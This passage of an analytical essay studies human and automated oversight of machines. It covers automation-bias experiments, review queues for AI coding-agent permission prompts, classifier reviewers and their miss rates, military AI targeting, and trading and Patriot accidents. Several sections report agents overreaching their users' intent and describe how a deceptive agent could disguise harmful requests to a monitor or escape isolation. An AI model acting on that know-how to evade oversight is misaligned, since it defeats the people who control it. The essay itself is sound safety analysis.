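Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, examine military decision aids, AI systems that give advice and leave a person to accept or reject it. On paper, the person is always in charge. For the control to be real, they argue, the person must be able to tell whether the machine has perceived things correctly, form a considered opinion of its recommendation, foresee the effects of acting on it, and reject it. In practice, that takes five things:

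- The reviewer has enough time to examine the evidence and think about it.
- Some of the evidence comes from a source other than the machine under review.
- There is a real alternative to approval, such as holding the action.
- The reviewer has the authority to refuse.
- The reviewer pays no penalty for refusing.

Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrules the machine takes the blame personally, whereas one who follows its bad advice can blame the machine. This gives even a reviewer with plenty of time a reason to approve what the machine recommends.

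People also have to be willing to use an alternative. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who receive AI advice become less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong. Offering them money for accuracy made them more willing to withhold judgement, with or without the advice. An "unsure" button may therefore help little unless reviewers have some reason to press it.

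Time can be short because of an inherent limit, such as a missile's flight time, or because an organisation creates the shortage itself. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would ease the first kind of shortage much, since even a very accurate system makes rare errors that somebody would have to check for. Their example of the second kind comes from press reports, based on anonymous sources, about Israel's use of AI to list bombing targets in Gaza. The sources said that the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

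Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of the system reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, more time would have changed little, because the reviewers would have been applying the commanders' standard. The dispute is about which condition failed, and the remedy depends on which one it was.

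### What haste does to judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether time pressure makes it worse. In the study, 316 online participants worked on logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens, with all the necessary information on the screen. Some had no timer, while others saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which they could overrun. The AI's advice was wrong or second-best 40% of the time. One group saw the advice along with the puzzle, and another had to answer before seeing it.

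| | Accuracy: no timer / timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer / timer | Poor advice followed: no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

(The accuracy scores give half marks for a second-best medicine. The AI alone would have scored 70%.)

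Judged by accuracy, people with AI advice coped well with the timer, but partly because they relied on advice that was usually good. A reviewer's job is to catch bad advice, and hurried people who saw the advice first followed it in 59% of the cases where it was bad. Having people answer before seeing the advice seems to have helped, though it added 14 seconds per puzzle under the timer. In a related experiment with 159 people, participants who had worked under a timer behaved in much the same way after it was removed, so reviewers might keep the habits they form in busy periods even when they have more time.

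These were lay people solving unfamiliar puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI improved their estimates on average. But in 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or 7%, the expert's unaided estimate had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold, while the AI's estimate and the expert's assisted estimate were both on the wrong side.

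The countdown did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse. The experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Each average comes from only 19 cases, and some experts might have changed their minds between sessions without any AI. The pathologists still look much less suggestible than the puzzle-solvers, although the 7% and the 59% are not directly comparable, because the 7% is a share of all judgements and the 59% is a share of only those made with poor advice. The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

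A hurried reviewer can also make a good system's decisions less accurate. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they had been told was right 92.3% of the time. The system improved people's accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. But on average, people using the system were less accurate than the system alone, so they must have overruled more of its right answers than its wrong ones.

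Time pressure also increases misses more than false alarms. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high pressure, with missed items rising by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4. If the same happens in AI oversight, a rushed engineer will mostly err by letting dangerous actions through, which for many agents is the more harmful mistake.

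More time to decide does not help reviewers who can no longer see the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a series of images for 0.65 seconds each, marked "enemy" or "civilian". One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. They could take as long as they liked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and when it disagreed they changed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but when the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance.

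Extra time is little help to an engineer who has only the agent's own summary to read. Asking reviewers whether they defer too much won't establish whether they do. In the military field study *Robots in the moral loop*, nobody with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but few people would describe themselves that way.

### Whether training helps

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the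 most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and more knowledge corrects this.

Switching is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice could be right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five untimed practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The study therefore shows how readily people defer when they can hardly do the task themselves, and a competent reviewer may behave differently.

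Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the survey group did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52%, but they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for this and for knowledge of AI.

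Military training may be why the cadets were harder to mislead, but the comparison can't establish that, because the cadets had volunteered and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They failed to follow correct AI advice about as often as the public did (44.4% of trials against 45.1%), though some of them may simply have been confident in their first answer.

An undergraduate thesis tested a more specific remedy by putting 113 people in a position rather like Petrov's. Each had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators about a fictional crisis with North Korea, estimate the chance of a nuclear attack and decide whether to strike first. They completed four practice crises with feedback before the real test. In that test, the indicators looked mild, but the AI adviser put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike. Of the people whose adviser had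 been reliable in the practice crises, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those who had no adviser.

In a third group, the adviser had made one glaring error during practice, and only 9.1% launched. Seeing the machine fail once seems to have led people to use their own judgement. But the percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the main contrast is between eleven launches in one group and three in another. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise, and those who saw the adviser fail had seen it recently. The thesis also had no group with a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive.

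The warning in the final crisis was unsupported, so nobody knows whether people who had seen the machine fail would also have dismissed a correct one. Drills for AI overseers should therefore also include real problems that the machine catches and the person is likely to miss.

Such drills may become more necessary as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has watched an agent get thousands of steps right has had little practice at noticing errors.

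### Taking back control

Refusing a recommendation is easier than taking over a task already in motion. For automated driving, the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds over 520 cases, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Age, traffic, the kind of warning and what the driver was doing beforehand can all affect the time, so it would be a mistake to design around the average.

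Reacting is also only the first part of taking over. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control. But in road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Experience and a good working memory improve a driver's chances, according to *Highly automated driving*, but half a second is too short for either to help much.

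The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of assuming how quickly people will respond. The airliner had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. Certification relied on the assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The crews of the two aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, also had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. American accident investigators pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had left those out.

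A response time measured for one clear, expected fault is a poor guide to how long someone will need when a fault sets off several alarms at once. An engineer may need only seconds to press "stop" in a drill, but many minutes to work out which of six alerts matters and what state the agent has left the files in. Unlike a driver or pilot, though, an engineer can usually pause the agent first and work out the problem afterwards.

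### Someone to blame, or a useful check?

On a pessimistic reading of this evidence, a hurried human adds little except someone to hold responsible. Amoroso and colleagues call the result a "façade of control". Such a reviewer may be worse than none, because an organisation with somebody to blame has less reason to fix the machine. The drone experiment fits this reading well, and so does the face-matching study, in which the average person made the system less accurate. Both tested lay people who had to judge from memory, with no second source to consult.

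On the more hopeful reading, training, experience of machine error and better displays can restore useful judgement. The evidence from the cadets and the thesis supports the first two, with the reservations above. The best evidence for better displays is the answer-first arrangement in the puzzle experiment. Swaroop and colleagues also found that the half of their participants who deferred least did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, even under the timer. This is partly circular, since people who follow bad advice less often will score higher. But participants who deferred little in the first ten minutes also did better than the AI alone and people without AI in the last ten, so an employer could probably identify good reviewers in advance.

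Neither interpretation is based on tests of trained officers in a real emergency. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and the pathologists, who come closest to working professionals, did an online exercise that could not harm patients. Real stakes might make people more careful, or stress might make them more dependent on the machine. Real warning crews also work in teams, with telephones, procedures and other screens. These helped crews a great deal in 1979 and 1980, and none of the experiments reproduced them.

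The pessimists are probably right about a lone reviewer who has ten seconds and sees only what the machine provides. Judging by the cadets, training may roughly halve such a person's error rate, but it cannot supply missing evidence. The hopeful reading is more plausible when the reviewer has minutes, knows the task and can look at a separate record. The owner of an AI agent can usually choose which of these situations to create. Amoroso and colleagues recommend systems that deliberately slow down when the stakes are high. An agent could pause before a risky step and show its reasons for taking it only after the engineer has read the separate record and written down a first opinion.

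## How many machine decisions people can review

A president who receives a missile warning has one decision to make and too little time to make it. An engineer who supervises AI agents may have plenty of time for any single request but have five hundred to review before the end of the day. Either situation can exhaust a reviewer. A longer deadline helps the president, but it won't help the engineer for long if requests keep arriving faster than one person can read them.

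Nuclear history offers little guidance on reviewing large numbers of decisions, because missile-warning officers rarely have to make many. NORAD made 255 evaluations in 1983, or about five a week. A developer using coding agents can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions in a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### A queue with one reviewer

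Suppose that one person reviews requests from a group of agents and takes a minute over each on average, so the most this person can handle is 60 an hour. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest model of such a queue:

*average hours to a decision = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − requests per hour)*

The result is the time from a request's arrival to the decision, including the minute of review. The last column of the table shows how many requests would miss a ten-minute decision window.

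| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Requests that take over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 85% |
| 70 | 100% | Keeps growing | Eventually nearly all |

At 55 requests an hour, the reviewer has an average of five free minutes an hour. Requests still take an average of 12 minutes from arrival to decision, because they arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't save idle minutes for busy spells. At 70 an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, about 80 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about 80 minutes to reach the front.

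The model is probably optimistic about AI agents, because it leaves out the bursts of requests that a single faulty update can cause.

When reviewers get more requests than they can handle, the effect on control depends on what happens by default to the requests they don't reach. If the agent waits, positive control suffers, because work that the owner ordered happens late or not at all. If the software approves a request automatically after ten minutes, negative control suffers, especially on the busiest days, when something is most likely to be wrong.

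### Three ways to shorten the queue

A manager with 55 requests an hour can add reviewers, spend less time on each request or send fewer requests to people.

| Change | Average time to a decision | Positive control | Negative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | – | – |
| Add a second reviewer | 1.3 minutes | Better | Much the same, if the second reviewer is as good |
| Cut the average review to 30 seconds | 0.9 minutes | Better | Worse, because reviewers miss more |
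| Send 40 requests an hour instead of 55 | 3 minutes | Better | Depends on what is in the other 15 |

Only adding a second reviewer speeds up decisions without weakening the check. But both reviewers would be idle more than half the time, and a company that runs ten times as many agents would need several times as many people. Shorter reviews look cheapest, and reviewers may adopt them without telling anyone. The experiments on hurried judgement suggest that hurried reviewers would let more bad actions through and rely more on the machine.

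Sending people fewer requests is the only one of the three options that can keep up with a rapidly growing number of agents. Its safety depends on how the manager chooses which requests to leave out. The manager can leave out requests to read a harmless file with almost no risk, but it is much riskier to leave out every request from an agent that has behaved well so far.

### What users do with permission prompts

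Many users of coding agents have already reduced the number of decisions they review. They approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in the figures described earlier, and Anthropic put the rate at 97% in August 2026. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. One decision about a plan can also replace many decisions about its steps, provided that the agent sticks to the plan.

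Users also write standing permissions, often very broad ones. Almost half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

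Most stretches of unattended work are still short. In a February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of these stretches, and experienced users, who approve fewer individual steps, did so in about 9%. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. That position is reasonable given how people treat approval prompts, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context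 or a correction (32% of cases), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Moving from a human in the loop, who approves each action, to a human on the loop, who can interrupt, also hides overload. Too many approval requests produce a visible backlog, but actions that don't need approval continue however few of them the person has reviewed. In Anthropic's data from businesses that build on its models, some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

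### Automated reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by giving most of the reviewing to a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit those inside the user's project without review. The second model, a classifier, allows or blocks most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

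The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about anything the first blocks, and may let it through. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions taken by its own staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
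|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

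The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but makes misses more than twice as common. Under the rule for setting alarm thresholds, it would probably be better to block irreversible actions on the first stage alone, because a false block does little harm here. The agent receives a reason with each refusal and usually finds another way, and the system involves a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

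For everyday commands, the second stage makes more sense. If the classifier blocked one harmless action in twelve, many users would go back to having no checks. OpenAI made a similar choice with a model that reviews code. Because people bypass checks that are slow or raise too many false alarms, it accepted that the model would catch somewhat fewer faults.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The queue model omits this decline because it assumes that review quality stays constant throughout a session.

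Human review would have added less to the classifier than expected from the averages, because the testers rarely caught dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

There are reasons to discount the result. Anthropic was testing its own product before making it the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups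 may have been doing different work. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these objections to explain entirely. For routine prompts in a long session, the classifier is very likely the better reviewer.

OpenAI's version shows how much such a filter can shorten the queue. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do only limited harm, and needed no approval. The automated reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask its user. If the 10,000 actions took place within an hour, twelve people would be needed to review all 720 requests at one a minute, while one person could review the last three in three minutes.

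A filter this strong leaves nearly all of the negative control to the sandbox and the reviewing model. In tests with artificial cases, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of attempts by outsiders to hijack the agent for purposes such as stealing secrets. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still misled the reviewer. They also don't think it protects against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

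Automated review does worse on harder tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside study that tested Anthropic's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The study found that the system missed most of the risky actions, many of which were edits to project files, which the classifier never examines. The reviewing model may also share blind spots with the agent, since each company uses one of its own models to check another.

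Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment with the testers suggests that such a review should be quite different from a permission prompt. A prompt that interrupts other work after fifty harmless ones is close to the worst way to ask for someone's judgement. If the filter cuts requests from 720 an hour to three, the same person could spend twenty minutes on each.

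### Ten thousand agents at once

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, sent one another 2.7 million messages and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

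If one person can watch one agent, watching 1% of 10,000 agents live would take 100 people at a time. Over 88 hours, that is 8,800 hours of work, or 1,100 eight-hour shifts. The true figure would be lower because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run, but 99% of the activity would still go unwatched.

Reading a sample of the messages takes much less time. At one message a minute, 1% of them would take 450 hours, or about five people reading at once. Whether a sample is enough depends on how often the problem occurs. If 500 of the 2.7 million messages showed agents agreeing to get round a restriction, a random 1% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If only one message did, the chance of seeing it would be 1%. Sampling can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but it is nearly useless against a single disastrous step, which an automatic block or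 a reviewer has to stop before the agent takes it.

OpenAI did monitor the agents and keep them isolated. It also had an advantage few overseers share, because a computer could check the finished proof. The check took another 17 hours and settled whether the proof was right without anyone having to follow how the agents found it. It couldn't show whether an agent had tried to break out of its isolation along the way, so the process still needed monitoring. A company whose agents negotiate contracts or treat patients has no such test even for the result.

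### Targets in Gaza and Iran

Armies face the same problem when software proposes targets faster than staff can check them. The consequences are far worse than for most coding agents because a strike is irreversible, and a high approval rate that would be tolerable for reversible commands may lead to deaths.

The press reports from Gaza described earlier gave figures of about 20 seconds of review per target and 100 targets a day. If both figures describe the same work, which is uncertain, one person could have done a day's reviews in about 33 minutes. In an eight-hour shift, that person could have spent almost five minutes on each target. The number of targets would then not explain why reviews were so short, and the cause would lie in what commanders asked reviewers to check. More time alone would not have been enough. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites media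 investigations that found Israeli forces did too little to corroborate targets that AI had recommended.

The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. By its 32nd day, the US administration said it had struck 11,000 targets (Democracy Now!, 2026), or more than 300 a day. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites officials who said the military used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes.

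On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its own investigation in late October. The New York Times reported the investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) discusses this finding.

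No published official finding establishes what part AI played. The most specific account comes from people involved in the internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes' summary, they said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. In March, Semafor's sources had blamed people, not AI. These accounts can largely be reconciled, since people maintained the faulty record, software may have passed it on, and people approved the strike.

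More time with the same information might not have saved the school. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst had written a note that could have corrected them, but they missed it because the systems were not connected. Recent satellite photographs showed new walls and a separate entrance, and officers are supposed to consult such images when a target's data are old. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that people blamed the fast opening phase for the failure to recheck.

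Speed explains only part of this, because a school is a fixed site that can be checked in advance. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose headline goes further than its evidence, summarises Bloomberg's findings in more detail. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the walls at Minab had been visible from space since about 2017. If a proper check takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets in one day would take about 42 people working round the clock. Six or seven people could do it over a month of ordinary working days beforehand. But Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that commanders had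 ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence.

Central Command has since added automated checks, much as the AI companies have. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes that let Maven recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a check that relies only on them could repeat their errors. The military has also added public information about civilian activity, which is more promising because it comes from a different source.

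It will be hard to tell how well the new checks work. Anthropic and OpenAI can count how often people and classifiers approve an agent's actions. But when reporters asked about particular airstrikes, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without a record of which strikes involved AI, nobody can calculate how often reviewers rejected the software's recommendations, or how often they should have.

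## Accidents in which machines acted faster than people

Investigators of several accidents outside nuclear command had logs or recordings timed to the second. These records can be used to work out when someone could first have noticed the problem, when the harm occurred, and when a person responded. People were supervising the machines in these accidents, but the supervision failed in different ways. In one case, a person made the error while the machine was working properly.

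### A five-second pause in the Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the official investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m., when the market was already unsettled, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

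The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. The company had made a sale of this size before, using manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

Volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought some of the first contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. As volume rose, the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. By then, standing offers to buy were below 1% of their morning level, and the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011),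 in *The Flash Crash*, concluded from trading records that the high-frequency firms did not start the crash but made it worse.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. During the pause, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the rest, more than half of its total, during the recovery, when buyers had returned and its selling did far less harm.

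CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause with helping the recovery, and points out that share prices were still falling steeply when futures trading stopped. CME was defending its own safeguard, but the regulators also thought the pause had worked. The timing of the recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it, because the safeguard triggers only after an extreme fall, when some rebound may be due anyway. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so the pause probably helped by giving buyers, many of them computers, time to place orders before the next sale went through. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought five seconds had been enough that day but might not be after a big piece of real news.

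Other pauses did damage. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers left. A few shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. CME's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas these firms withdrew while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Halting one AI agent could cause similar trouble if other agents continue to depend on its work.

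The fund got the sale it had ordered, so positive control worked, but negative control was missing because the program had no price at which it would stop selling.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

Two years later the broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

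In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and never retested the rest of Power Peg. On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept trading for customers whose orders were already complete. This turned 212 orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

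At 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, a Knight system began emailing staff an error message that mentioned Power Peg. It sent 97 of these emails. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, could not block orders, and lagged when trading was heavy.

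The right people were present and could see that something was wrong, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The system kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Negative control failed when the server sent orders nobody wanted, and positive control of the stop failed when staff could not halt them. More time would not have helped much. Disconnecting would have delayed some customers' orders, but the losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Knight also knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies.

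Knight had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk left test data in use after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. NORAD had made a similar mistake in 1979, when it let a simulated attack onto live screens. Knight fixed the system involved but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere, and the SEC criticised it for making changes that would prevent only an exact repeat.

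### Two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, which puts the human on the loop. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for over 35 years, explains in his memoir *Patriot Wars* that ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to direct each step. One type of Iraqi missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, according to teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

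A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for a friendly identification signal, received none and fired, killing both men on board.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery's crew had followed the rules. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little independent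 evidence about what was in the sky.

Waiting a little longer would probably have saved the aircraft. The inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

After this accident, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. In April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died.

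The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. That is consistent with a false track on all their screens, but it doesn't explain how the order to prepare became an order to fire. Hawley's account is more useful to a designer because it does. The standby rule was meant to strengthen negative control, and it would have worked if preparing and firing had been separate steps.

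An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever human control the manual describes.

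### A working radar on the Vincennes

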